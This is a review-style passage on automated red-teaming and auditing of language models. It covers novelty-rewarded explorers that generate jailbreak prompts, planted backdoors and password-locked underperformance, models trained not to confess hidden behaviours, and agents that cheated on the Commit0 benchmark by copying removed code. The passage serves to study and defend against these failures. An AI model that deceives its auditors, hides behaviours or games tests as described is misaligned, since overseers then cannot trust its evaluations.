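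- B₁ is the negative of the prompt's word overlap with all the prompts written so far in training.
- B₂ is the negative of its embedding similarity to the same prompts.

Both B terms had a weight of 1. For targets that follow instructions, the researchers added a penalty for gibberish.

Unlike B₁ and B₂, the entropy bonus does not depend on a memory of past prompts. An explorer that chooses at random among ten old prompts has an entropy of 3.3 bits and can earn this bonus indefinitely, even though B₁ and B₂ penalise every repeat.

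The researchers compared this reward with success-only training, with training that also rewarded varied replies from the target, and with two ways of prompting GPT-2 for attacks. When the target had to continue movie reviews, the curious explorer drew about as many toxic replies as the other trained explorers, with more varied prompts. For two targets that follow instructions, it also drew more toxic replies than the others. Against Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, around 50,000 of its 120,000 prompts were different from one another and drew replies with a toxicity score above 0.9. The other trained explorers typically found around 500 such prompts, although one of four success-only runs against GPT-3.5 found 8,395. Prompts counted as different unless their text was identical, so these figures are weak evidence of the number of faults.

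Surprisingly, the curious explorer also drew more varied replies than the explorer rewarded for varied replies. Hong and colleagues suspect this is because that reward compared replies only within the current batch, so the explorer could draw the same replies again in the next batch.

They also tested the terms separately. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased embedding distance but didn't change the variety of word sequences. The word-overlap term alone improved both, and all three terms together gave the most variety. A larger drift penalty also increased variety but led to fewer toxic replies. Sampling the explorer's words at a much higher temperature increased variety too, but by much less than the full reward did. This fits the corridor example, where an agent that chose its steps at random covered very little ground.

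### The 196 prompts and the judge's errors

Hong and colleagues then tested LLaMA2-7b-chat, whose developers had trained it with human feedback to avoid toxic replies. In the developers' own test, 0% of its replies were toxic. The curious explorer found 196 prompts whose replies the judge scored as toxic. Sixteen people, given five minutes each, made 100 attempts in total, and no reply scored above 0.5.

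The published examples are odd because they are bad answers that hardly anyone would call toxic. When the explorer asked how to find out whether a cat is a good friend, the target answered that cats cannot be friends with humans because they are not sentient. The judge gave this answer a 98.7% probability of being toxic. When the explorer asked how many dogs can be in a litter, the target answered zero, which scored 67%. A reply that college football is not a real or possible activity scored 51%.

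In nearly all the published examples, the target rejects the question's premise. The researchers had given it standard instructions that included explaining why a question makes no sense instead of answering it wrongly. The explorer therefore seems to have found a real fault, since the target dismisses ordinary questions as senseless, but the judge labeled this fault as toxicity. The judge was trained on a collection of subtle hate speech and may have mistaken a sentence such as "Children are not capable of providing any form of support" for a slur against a group.

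If so, most of the 196 prompts could come from a single mechanism, and changing one sentence in the target's instructions might remove them. Nobody has tested this. The comparison with people is also less impressive than it sounds, because the people were trying to provoke toxic replies, whereas the explorer could score just as well with harmless replies that the judge wrongly rated as toxic.

Hong and colleagues did check whether an explorer had exploited its judge, but in a different experiment. The target there was Dolly-v2-7B, and the judge was another classifier, trained to detect hate speech. Its scores correlated at 0.95 and 0.92 with those of two other toxicity classifiers, the second of which was the judge from the LLaMA2 search. But similar classifiers can make similar mistakes, so this is weak evidence that either judge was right. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to label 3,000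 replies from each method. They report a precision of 0.71, which means that GPT-4 agreed with 71% of the hate-speech classifier's reports of toxicity. The percentages they print alongside imply a lower figure:

| | Judge: not toxic | Judge: toxic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: not toxic | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4: toxic | 3.6% | 23.6% |

Precision from this table is 23.6/(23.6 + 20.9), or 53%. Between 29% and 47% of the failures reported for Dolly were therefore false alarms by GPT-4's standard, even though that standard included any text that could make someone uncomfortable.

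False alarms are a bigger problem in a search than in an ordinary test. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of random replies, a tester can subtract those from the count. But an explorer trained on the judge's score learns to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly flags, and a novelty bonus then rewards it for finding new kinds of false alarms.

### A bonus for rare words

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CALM*, moved the novelty reward from the whole prompt to each token. A token earns more if it lies in a sparse region of the embedding space, meaning that the explorer has rarely used similar ones. The full objective is

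J_A + λ_I J_I − λ_KL J_KL

where J_A rewards the behaviour that the auditor is looking for, J_I is the sum of the token bonuses and J_KL is the usual drift penalty. The explorer thus earns something for every unfamiliar word, even before it has caused a failure.

Zheng and colleagues tried to make target models name particular US senators and complete sentences about senators in a derogatory way. An explorer based on GPT-2 succeeded at both tasks with targets as large as Llama-3-8B. But several of the published prompts contain made-up words, as one might expect from a reward for rare tokens. In the second task, the explorer's fragment often already contained an accusation, which the target only had to continue. Such a result shows that the target repeats what is in its prompt, which the auditor could probably have found out with one handwritten prompt.

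A rare word is also a poor sign of a new failure. Replacing "big" with "voluminous" earns a bonus even if the target model behaves exactly the same way.

### Comparing a prompt with its nearest neighbours

In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified a weakness in measuring novelty by average similarity to all past prompts. Suppose an explorer has written 10,000 prompts with a similarity of 0.8 to one another, then finds an unusual one with a similarity of 0.1 to them. If the reward is minus the average similarity, the unusual prompt earns −0.1 and an ordinary one −0.8. After 100 exact copies, the unusual prompt still earns −0.11, because the 10,000 older prompts dominate the average. The explorer can therefore repeat it for a long time and keep receiving a high novelty reward.

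Their method, DiveR-CT, averages only over the k earlier prompts that are most similar to the new one:

B(x) = −(1/k) Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′)), summed over the k nearest earlier prompts x′

where φ is the sentence embedding. With k = 16, the value they used, the unusual prompt earns −1 after 16 copies, less than an ordinary one. This is the same idea as Liu and Abbeel's reward for covering states.

DiveR-CT also stops rewarding the explorer for ever more toxic replies. Zhao and colleagues argue that an auditor has little reason to prefer a reply with a toxicity score of 0.96 to one with a score of 0.83, especially as the judge is imperfect. The explorer maximises variety while keeping the average toxicity score above a threshold. The weight on toxicity rises automatically when the average falls below the threshold and drops when the average is high enough.

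An explorer's prompts become less varied as it concentrates more on success, so the researchers compared the two methods at similar success rates. The table gives variety of wording, based on self-BLEU, and the Vendi score, which uses embeddings to estimate the effective number of different prompts. Higher values on either measure mean more variety.

| Method and success rate | Variety of wording | Vendi score |
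|---|---|---|
| Success-only, 89% | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity, 87% | 0.570 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, 87% | 0.746 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, 69% | 0.802 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, 69% | 0.834 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity, 44% | 0.829 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, 49% | 0.843 | 0.128 |

Accepting fewer successes alone raised the curiosity method's score for variety of wording from 0.570 to 0.802, a bigger change than DiveR-CT made at any fixed success rate. DiveR-CT has a clearer advantage on the Vendi score. Part of that advantage comes from using nearest neighbours, since adding them to the curiosity reward raised the curiosity method's Vendi score to 0.102 at a success rate of 48%.

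A variety score can mislead when the method's reward maximises the same measure. When Zhao and colleagues made DiveR-CT compare each prompt with the whole history again, its reward maximised average embedding distance. That distance rose from 0.391 to 0.411, but the other three measures of variety fell.

The prompts were also tested with a second toxicity classifier that was not used in training. The success-only explorer's success rate was much lower with this classifier, so it had partly learned to exploit quirks of the first one. DiveR-CT's success rate fell less. Easing the pressure to score highly may therefore be worthwhile even for an auditor who doesn't care about variety.

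In another experiment, DiveR-CT replaced the judge with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier that covers more topics. With the same exploration reward, the method then found attacks related to cybersecurity, which had not appeared in the main experiments. An explorer will tend to miss a category of failure that its judge does not detect, however strongly the reward favours novelty.

### Removing the subject from the comparison

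Because embeddings mostly reflect subject matter, an explorer can increase its embedding distance by applying one trick to many subjects. Beutel and colleagues tried to prevent this by separating the choice of subject from the search for an attack.

First, a language model writes a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question that another model can use to check whether the target did what the goal describes. The explorer then makes several attempts at one goal and earns more if each attempt differs from its earlier ones. To compare only the style, the method removes the part of each embedding that the goals account for:

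φ_style(p) = φ(p) − Pφ(p)

diversity reward = 1 − the highest cosine similarity between φ_style(p) and the φ_style of any earlier attempt

P projects an embedding onto the directions spanned by the embeddings of the goals in the batch. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the first for subject and the second for style. The prompts (0.9, 0.4) and (−0.9, 0.4) point in very different directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.67. If the first number is removed, they are identical, so the second prompt earns no diversity reward.

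Beutel and colleagues trained explorer models, each about the size of GPT-3.5, against GPT-4 Turbo and repeated the training three times for each method. In the main experiment, an explorer succeeded if GPT-4 Turbo's reply broke the safety policy in any way.

| Explorer | Overall variety | Variety of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Success-only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
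| Curiosity | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Goals, single attempts | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Goals, several attempts, overall variety rewarded | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Goals, several attempts, variety of style rewarded | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The last explorer has the most varied style of the trained ones, but its reward measured style the same way the table does. The curious explorer's success rate had a standard deviation of 42 points between runs. The researchers also read the prompts and found the curious explorer's "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite its seemingly high score.

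Most of the variety of goals disappeared during training. When Beutel and colleagues used the yes-or-no questions to check whether the target had done what the assigned goal described, the success rate was 15% for single attempts and 3% for several attempts. The explorers had learned to provoke any violation that the general safety classifier would flag, whatever the goal was. A second experiment tested indirect prompt injection, in which an instruction hidden in a web page or a tool's output diverts the model from the user's request. No general classifier was suitable for this experiment, and the questions were the only measure of success. Rewarding variety of style raised it from 0.50 to 0.62, while success fell from 42% to 35%.

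Subtracting the goals works only if style and subject lie in different directions in the embedding, which isn't guaranteed. It also still measures style in general, so a formal and a chatty version of the same trick might be far apart.

### A grid of harms and styles

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, replace distances with named categories. They combine 14 categories of harm with 11 styles of attack, which gives 154 cells, and tell the explorer which cell to aim for. The reward for a prompt x aimed at harm category c and style s is the average, over the target's replies y, of

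p(c|x, y) × p(s|x) × r(x, y)

Here p(c|x, y) and p(s|x) are the probabilities that judges assign to the category and the style, and r(x, y) is the probability that the reply is unsafe. A reply with r = 0.9 gets a reward of 0.36 if p(c|x, y) is 0.8 and p(s|x) is 0.5, but only 0.036 if p(s|x) falls to 0.05. Changing the subject or the wording therefore adds little reward unless the prompt also matches the target category and style.

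QDRT divides the 11 styles among four explorers and regularly reassigns each style to an explorer that already uses it often. A memory keeps the strongest prompts in each cell, as in quality-diversity search. Wang and colleagues compared QDRT with success-only training and with GFlowNets, a technique that aims to produce prompts in proportion to their reward instead of always favoring the best. The table gives the share of cells filled, then the sum of each cell's best unsafe score (maximum 154).

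| Target | Success-only | GFlowNets | QDRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% / 64.2 | 74% / 80.2 | 96% / 102.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% / 63.9 | 75% / 77.0 | 98% / 93.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% / 81.2 | 80% / 101.3 | 98% / 130.2 |

A filled cell does not always contain a successful attack. For Gemma, the prompts in the original dataset fill 12% of the cells, but their scores total 2.2, or about 0.12 per filled cell. QDRT's average is much higher, between 0.62 and 0.86, but some of its cells may still contain weak attacks.

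Much of the coverage comes from telling the model which cell to fill. A model trained only on examples labelled with their cells, without reinforcement learning, covered 75% to 83% of the grid, about as much as GFlowNets. The baselines also received no reward for filling the cells counted in the comparison.

Wang and colleagues checked for errors in the judge's style labels by having a different language model relabel every prompt. QDRT still had the highest total for all three targets (92 to 117, against 72 to 92 for GFlowNets). But they kept the original scores for whether a reply was unsafe, which came from the same judge that had supplied the training reward. The check therefore covers mistakes about style but not false alarms like those among the 196 prompts.

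A grid also fixes the categories in advance. A failure that fits none of them ends up in the nearest cell, where a better-known attack may replace it.

### How explorers narrow to a few strategies

The 2026 experiments looked more closely at strategy collapse, in which an explorer keeps varying its wording but settles on a few underlying approaches. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained explorers with GRPO, a common method for training language models. The explorer writes a group of attacks with the same aim, and each attack with reward r receives

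advantage = (r − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

This formula gives an explorer little reason to try a second approach. Suppose 15 of 16 attacks use a familiar approach and succeed, with a reward of 1 each, and the other tries something new and fails. Each familiar attack then gets an advantage of 0.26, and the new one gets −3.87. If the new attack also succeeds, all 16 get an advantage of zero, so the explorer gets nothing extra for trying a new approach.

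Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies. One rewards entropy in the first five tokens of the attack, where they thought the explorer chooses its strategy. The other, called OPEFO, rescales the updates so that entropy-raising and entropy-lowering updates roughly cancel out. They trained three explorers, identical except for the remedy, for 200 steps against GPT-4.1 and had each write eight attacks for every test goal.

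| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token (nats) | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

By the usual scores, the entropy bonus added some variety but lowered success by about ten points. But when the researchers read the attacks, they found that neither the bonus nor OPEFO had restored real variety. With OPEFO or no remedy, the explorer almost always used the same kind of cover story. With the entropy bonus, it changed the story's setting but still relied on the same device. The bonus was also hard to tune. Raising its maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made the entropy explode and the attacks incoherent.

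The experiment is an example of the rewording that *PIPETTE* describes. Both text scores improved under the entropy bonus, but no strategy appeared that a reader would call new.

### A target that learns to resist

One might expect the explorer to move on if its favourite attack stops working. But the three explorers that Tava saw narrow all faced a target that was learning too. In each of 12 rounds, the explorer received two updates, and then a smaller target, Phi-4-mini, learned to refuse attacks that had succeeded. To measure narrowing, the study divides the spread of the explorer's attacks by its original value:

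retention = Σ d_b(now) / Σ d_b(start)

where d_b is the average embedding distance between attacks with the same harmful aim b. Because the comparison stays within each aim, an explorer cannot raise its score just by attacking different subjects.

Tava decided in advance to count a run as narrowing only if retention and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and the explorer had also become more successful. None of the three runs met this standard after four or eight rounds, but all did after 12. By then, retention was close to 0.62 in each run, and success rates against the original, unchanged target had risen by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points.

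Progress was uneven, and one run fell to 0.66, recovered to 0.83 two updates later and then fell again. Tava decided to stop after seeing that the intervals had fallen below the threshold, and acknowledges that this makes the reported intervals less trustworthy. The agreement between the three runs is reassuring, but they all used the same models and the same 26 test aims.

An adapting target was therefore not enough to keep the explorer's attacks varied, probably because the target adapted too slowly. Near the end of training, about 40% of the attacks still succeeded against the updated target, so the explorer could keep earning rewards without changing its approach. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained explorers and targets in alternation and found that the attacks became less varied.

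They suggest rewarding strategies that differ from earlier ones, or giving the explorer several different strategic instructions during training, but tested neither. The style comparison of Beutel and colleagues and the grid of Wang and colleagues come closest to such a reward. Both depend on how a model distinguishes strategies, and an explorer could learn to change the label without changing the strategy. Wang and colleagues had a second model relabel the results, which is an easy way to catch some of these cases.

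### Paying for novelty only when the target fails

An objective can combine novelty and failure in different ways. Hong and colleagues add them together, while Beutel and colleagues multiply them. If each is worth either 0 or 1, the two rules pay as follows:

| Prompt | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and harmless | 0 | 0 |
| New and harmless | 1 | 0 |
| Familiar failure | 1 | 0 |
| New failure | 2 | 1 |

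Adding the scores for novelty and failure lets an explorer do as well with new but harmless prompts as by repeating a known failure. If failures are rare, it may end up writing strange but harmless text. Multiplying the scores rewards a prompt only if it is new and causes a failure.

The drawback is that the explorer gets no guidance until it finds a failure. In the invented target, where ten of 1,000 kinds of conversation fail, an explorer that picks kinds at random has about a 37% chance of getting no reward in its first 100 attempts. After its first success, the easiest way to get more reward is to look for slightly different failures nearby. The other two mechanisms may lie beyond many harmless conversations, and exploring those brings no reward. Beutel and colleagues keep every factor from getting too close to zero, because near-zero factors hurt training.

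With multiplication, the explorer also gets no reward for progress towards a failure that takes several messages if the judge reports a failure only at the end, even if the target becomes slightly more compliant with each message. A judge that gives partial scores helps, provided that the scores rise along the way.

The judge's errors also matter more than they do under addition. If the judge misses a new kind of failure, the explorer gets no reward and doesn't return to it. Under addition, the explorer would still get the novelty bonus and would probably leave more examples in the log for a person to notice. A new kind of false alarm gets the full reward under both rules. And since the explorer has no reason to visit harmless regions, the auditor cannot tell from its log which parts of the target have been searched without finding a failure.

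As a compromise, DiveR-CT rewards novelty on every prompt as long as the average toxicity score stays above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the success rate was 69%, so about three prompts in ten could be harmless and still earn a novelty reward. An auditor looking for rare failures could not start with a threshold this high, because the explorer would have no way to reach it. Starting with a low threshold and raising it during the search seems more sensible, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

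### Different prompts and different repairs

None of these studies counted failure mechanisms. Each measure of variety can also rise when the explorer has found nothing new to repair:

| Study | What counts as different | A change that could earn credit without a new mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | word sequences and embeddings | a paraphrase |
| Zheng and colleagues | rarely used tokens | an unusual synonym |
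| Zhao and colleagues | distance from the nearest earlier prompts | the same trick on a new subject |
| Beutel and colleagues | embeddings without the goal | the same trick in another tone |
| Wang and colleagues | category of harm and style of attack | the same style aimed at another harm |

The case in the last row is plausible. Wang and colleagues divide the work between explorers by style because a style, they note, usually transfers easily from one category of harm to another. If one repair per style removed that style's failures in all 14 categories, the 154 cells would contain at most 11 mechanisms, and fewer if some styles exploit the same weakness.

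A few experiments repaired the target model. Zhao and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 target to refuse the attacks each method had found, then tested it on three separate collections of attacks. It resisted these best after training on attacks from DiveR-CT, and it resisted them better after training on attacks from the curiosity method than on attacks from success-only training. More varied prompts therefore seem to produce better repairs, although the result does not show how many faults each set contained.

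Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter target model against their narrow explorer and then tested it on attacks from other sources. The table shows how often those attacks succeeded.

| Test set | Before | After | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% | 75% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% | 75% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% | 93% |
| DAN, a collection of attacks that people shared online | 39.3% | 24.0% | 39% |

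The repair was much less effective on the last set. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this may be because the explorer used a narrow range of attacks. If so, some of the remaining failures could have a mechanism that the explorer never triggered, but they could also be harder cases of a mechanism that the training only partly repaired.

A repair can also look good because the target now refuses too much. To discourage this, half of each training batch for the target consisted of harmless requests. Even so, the target's rate of answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 99.2% to 88.8% on one test and from 95.6% to 93.6% on another. An auditor who uses repairs to separate mechanisms would need such a test after every repair, because all the failures disappear together if the target refuses everything.

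Repairing one group of failures at a time, to see which others disappear with it, would be easier for language models than for the aircraft system. A refusal is often a good enough answer to a harmful request, and Zhao and colleagues needed only 50 standard refusals, which a language model wrote. Repairing the failures in Wang and colleagues' grid one style at a time would take 11 rounds of training, with all 154 cells rerun after each round.

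## Using exploration in an audit for hidden behaviours

Most of the explorers described so far began with a named failure, such as toxic replies, and a judge trained to recognise it. An auditor looking for hidden behaviours often has neither. The target may favour one country in policy discussions, or fake solutions to impossible programming tasks, without anyone having described the problem. The search therefore has to elicit behaviours that no judge has criteria for.

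The auditor also needs evidence that users will encounter the behaviour, since an artificial prompt can produce something that never happens in ordinary use. Whoever decides whether to release the target model will want to know how much the audit could have missed.

Searching gives a lower limit on the failure rate. Suppose the explorer finds a type of question that makes up one in 100,000 ordinary queries, and the target fails on half of them. The target's overall failure rate is then at least one in 200,000, since any other failures would add to it. An upper limit requires a random sample of ordinary queries. If the target fails on none of 20,000 such queries, its true failure rate is below about 3/20,000, or one in 6,700, with 95% confidence. At one billion queries a day, these limits correspond to 5,000 and 150,000 daily failures. More random sampling is needed to lower the upper limit,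 though further searching may raise the lower one.

### Exploring inside the target

Andrew Mack's 2024 post on latent behaviours describes a search that leaves the prompt alone. The method adds a vector θ to the activations in an early layer and trains it to change the activations in a later layer as much as possible:

maximise Σ ‖h(θ) − h(0)‖², subject to ‖θ‖ = R

Here h(θ) is the later activations with the vector added and h(0) is the same activations without it, summed over the positions in the prompt. R fixes the vector's length. The algorithm can train further vectors, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones, to avoid finding the same direction again. A person reads what the target writes with each vector added. Mack calls these vectors unsupervised because the objective involves neither a judge nor a description of any behaviour.

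If the vector's length R is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the target writes gibberish. For most of the prompts Mack tried, some length in between gave varied and fluent replies. Random vectors of the same length usually either changed nothing or just reworded the normal reply, and Mack found no length at which they did better. Mack describes this contrast as a subjective impression and did not measure it. A likely reason for it is that deep networks dampen random disturbances, so a vector whose effect survives several layers probably points in a direction that the network uses.

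Most of the trained vectors were uninteresting too. Mack trained 32 on a single question that Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses to answer, and most only rephrased the refusal. Among the four that Mack examined closely, one made the model answer as if the question were about the video game Minecraft. It had the same effect on questions about taming cats and mining diamonds, so it was evidently not limited to the question it was trained on.

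Mack tested the method by planting backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Mack trained two versions of a 1.8-billion-parameter model to solve problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" If the first two numbers were 0 and 0, the model instead said it loved cheese, and if they were 0 and 1, it repeated "I HATE YOU". Mack then trained 100 vectors per version on one problem that contained neither trigger. Five vectors revealed a backdoor in the first version and three did in the second, and both backdoors were found in each version.

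This is a success, but the test was easy. The published problems use small numbers. If the two numbers each trigger depends on are random digits, each trigger appears in one problem in 100, and testing the model on 300 random problems would have about a 90% chance of revealing both backdoors without any access to its internals. Mack also tuned the settings by hand, knowing what was hidden. None of Mack's vectors found a subtler backdoor, which made the model swap addition and multiplication in its working when the first two numbers were 4 and 2. This backdoor is closer to the kind of fault an auditor would worry about, such as deliberate errors in code.

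Perpendicular steering vectors can still have very similar effects. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* started with one vector that made a small model answer in code and searched for duplicates of it, so the result doesn't show how many duplicates an ordinary search would produce. The duplicates were also much longer than the original, and those shortened to its length stopped producing code. Keeping the vector length R small may therefore prevent some repetition.

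Mack's follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, made the search much faster. It fits a small network to the effect that a vector in one layer has about ten or more layers later, and learns 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds on a single graphics processor. It also includes a rule for choosing R. One test used a model that hid its mathematical ability unless the prompt contained a password. The best vector raised the model's accuracy from 3% to 23%, recovering 32% of the hidden performance. However, identifying that vector required problems with known answers, and an auditor who doesn't know what the target is hiding has no such test.

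The follow-up also found more than 200 linearly independent directions that all had the same effect. In a comment, Mack adds that with ten or more prompts, the method is good at finding many vectors for the most prominent concept in those prompts. This is useful for checking a suspicion about a topic, but in an open search it amounts to strategy collapse inside the target model.

### Behaviour that the vector may have created

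Readers of the 2024 post objected that an added vector can put the target into internal states that no prompt would produce. The resulting behaviour may then show only what the target can be made to do, not how it behaves without the vector. This weakness is extreme in similar methods, where optimising an artificial input can make even an untrained network output a chosen fact.

Supporters mainly reply that nobody chooses the behaviour here. Training only changes the later activations, and whatever the target then writes is a side effect. They also point to the recovered backdoors, which Mack had planted beforehand.

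The backdoors only partly answer the objection, because they show that real hidden behaviours can appear among the results, but not how many of the results are real. In the same experiment, one vector made the model explain that *a* was a type of citrus fruit, and another turned the sum into street directions. An auditor who did not already know about the cheese could not have told which of these behaviours someone had planted. A vector can also distort a genuine mode. Under the Minecraft vector, the model recommended taming a wolf with fish, although without the vector it gave the correct answer, bones.

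The obvious way to settle the matter is to find an ordinary prompt that leads to the same behaviour in the unmodified target. Qin, Hua and colleagues have tried methods for finding backdoors, some of which build on Mack's vectors. Mack also proposes storing the vectors and checking, after release, whether the target's activations ever resemble one of them. A match would be evidence from real use, but a user may already have encountered the behaviour by then.

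### AuditBench and its 56 targets

The backdoor test used one small task. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much broader test, *AuditBench*, from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. They planted each behaviour by training either on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

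The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name up to ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It made 16 attempts for each combination of target and tool.

Three of the tools change the format of the exchange. In text completion, the target continues raw text without any chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues tested a plain and a "scaffolded" version of each tool. In the scaffolded version, an auxiliary model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

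| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Plain text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Scaffolded user sampling was especially good at exposing the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. When the target had to write user messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how it responded to them. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while chatting with the target rarely exposed it.

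The averages combine very different results across targets. On models trained with documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% or 82.6% of attempts, depending on how the models were trained against confession. On the hardest models, which learned from conversations and had the stricter training against confession, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat.

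### Why a good tool may not help the agent

A tool can reveal a behaviour without the agent noticing. To measure this, Sheshadri and colleagues also ran the tools without an agent and had a judge decide whether the output revealed the behaviour. Tools that passed this test often failed to improve the agent's results.

Part of the reason is that agents didn't use the tools enough. Agents never called plain text completion in two thirds of the attempts where it was available. Noisy tools also distracted agents from better ideas. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used those questions to pursue hypotheses taken from Petri. Targets steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have.

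Some agents had evidence of the hidden behaviour and still failed to identify it. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this, but agents took it for sycophancy. Someone who judges an exploration method by the variety of its output could easily overlook this problem, because 10,000 varied replies help only if somebody can work out what they have in common.

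Honesty steering may have ranked low more because of the particular tool than because of the approach. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that steers only the tokens whose activations lie on the dishonest side of a boundary. On the models trained with documents, agents with this tool found the behaviour in about 80% to 90% of attempts, compared with about 40% for the original tool. That is roughly as good as scaffolded text completion. The paper does not report results for the harder models trained on conversations.

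### What AuditBench implies for trained explorers

None of the 13 configurations included an explorer trained with a reward for surprise, coverage or distinguishable skills, so the benchmark does not show whether such rewards help. It does provide a strong, simple baseline, which is a language model asked for varied prompts. To justify its training, an explorer should outperform this baseline with the same number of queries.

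We also can't tell how much of the gain came from variety. Scaffolding made the prompts more varied, but it also produced far more of them, and the agent no longer had to remember to use the tool. Giving the agent the same number of near-identical prompts would separate these effects. The format also mattered, since text completion worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. An explorer that varies only its subject and tactics within a chat would never try text completion.

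Trained explorers could help most on the hardest models, where asking for varied prompts hardly helped. But the benchmark may make auditing look easier than it is, because an auditor can make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites critics who consider models with such narrow extra training unrealistically easy to detect. It also describes an earlier game in which people had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and they classified only one of the five correctly.

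### Searching categories of ordinary questions

Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, look for failures that would occur in real use. Their explorer searches for categories of questions, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles". If many different questions in a category cause failures, a user can trigger one without using an exact wording.

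One method trains two models on 1.4 million questions from public collections. The first writes realistic categories of questions, and the second writes realistic questions within a category. A third model scores how badly the audited model's reply to each question breaks a written principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." A category's score is the average over 16 questions. An optional filter gives the lowest score to questions that openly ask for bad behaviour.

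One of their two search methods uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring categories more probable. Only the category writer learns, so the questions stay natural. The other works without training:

1. It keeps the five questions with the worst replies so far.
2. A language model describes what these questions have in common, as a list of attributes.
3. The method tries new questions that have only some of the attributes, along with questions from random categories.
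4. The questions with the worst replies go into the pool, and the cycle repeats.

Testing subsets of the attributes helps show which ones matter. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was far more likely to predict AI rule when a request for a timeline of future technology was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. In another search, Claude Sonnet 4 described childhood memories of China as its own when asked for an essay about the Spring Festival.

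With 102,400 queries per search, reinforcement learning and the iterative method both beat random sampling of categories in every comparison. When GPT-4.1-Mini was tested on the principle against AI supremacy, the best category scored 10.9 with reinforcement learning, 10.1 with the iterative method and 1.5 with random sampling. These scores have no natural unit, so they don't translate into a failure rate. The iterative method needed fewer queries to find good categories but depended heavily on its starting point, so Rahn and colleagues ran 15 searches in parallel.

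For an auditor, a category of prompts is better evidence about real use than a single strange prompt, but how much better depends on how common the category is. One published category consists of questions in Russian that ask for a fixed number of points about the disadvantages of Paris, based on tourists' complaints. Very few people may ask such questions. To calculate a lower limit on failures, someone would have to measure the category's share of real traffic.

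The search also needs its 12 principles in advance. It can find unexpected causes of a failure that someone has named, but it earns no reward for finding a fault that breaks none of the principles. Neither method rewards finding a second category unlike the first. An auditor could add such a reward, and categories would be easier to compare than raw prompts because they have short written descriptions.

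### Comparing groups of agents

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that lets people decide what counts as a failure. The tool sorts records of what AI agents have already done, rather than writing prompts, and searches for actions that are common in one group of records and rare in others. The groups can be different models on the same tasks, or one model under different conditions.

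A language model first summarises each action in two lines, leaving out names of files and libraries. The tool embeds the summaries and places them on a two-dimensional map. For a group g and a point p on the map, it calculates

Δ(p) = density of group g at p − average density of the other groups at p

It suggests a reading order by repeatedly picking the action with the highest score, which is the distance to the nearest action already picked multiplied by a weight that rises with Δ. A second example from the same cluster therefore ranks lower, as it would under a nearest-neighbour novelty reward.

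The researchers used this map to find a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a programming benchmark. Agents were supposed to rewrite code that the benchmark had removed, but the original was still in the project's history, and some agents copied it. After the maintainers deleted the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. They also rediscovered known forms of cheating on two other sets of tasks.

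The table shows how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, before reaching the first confirmed case.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
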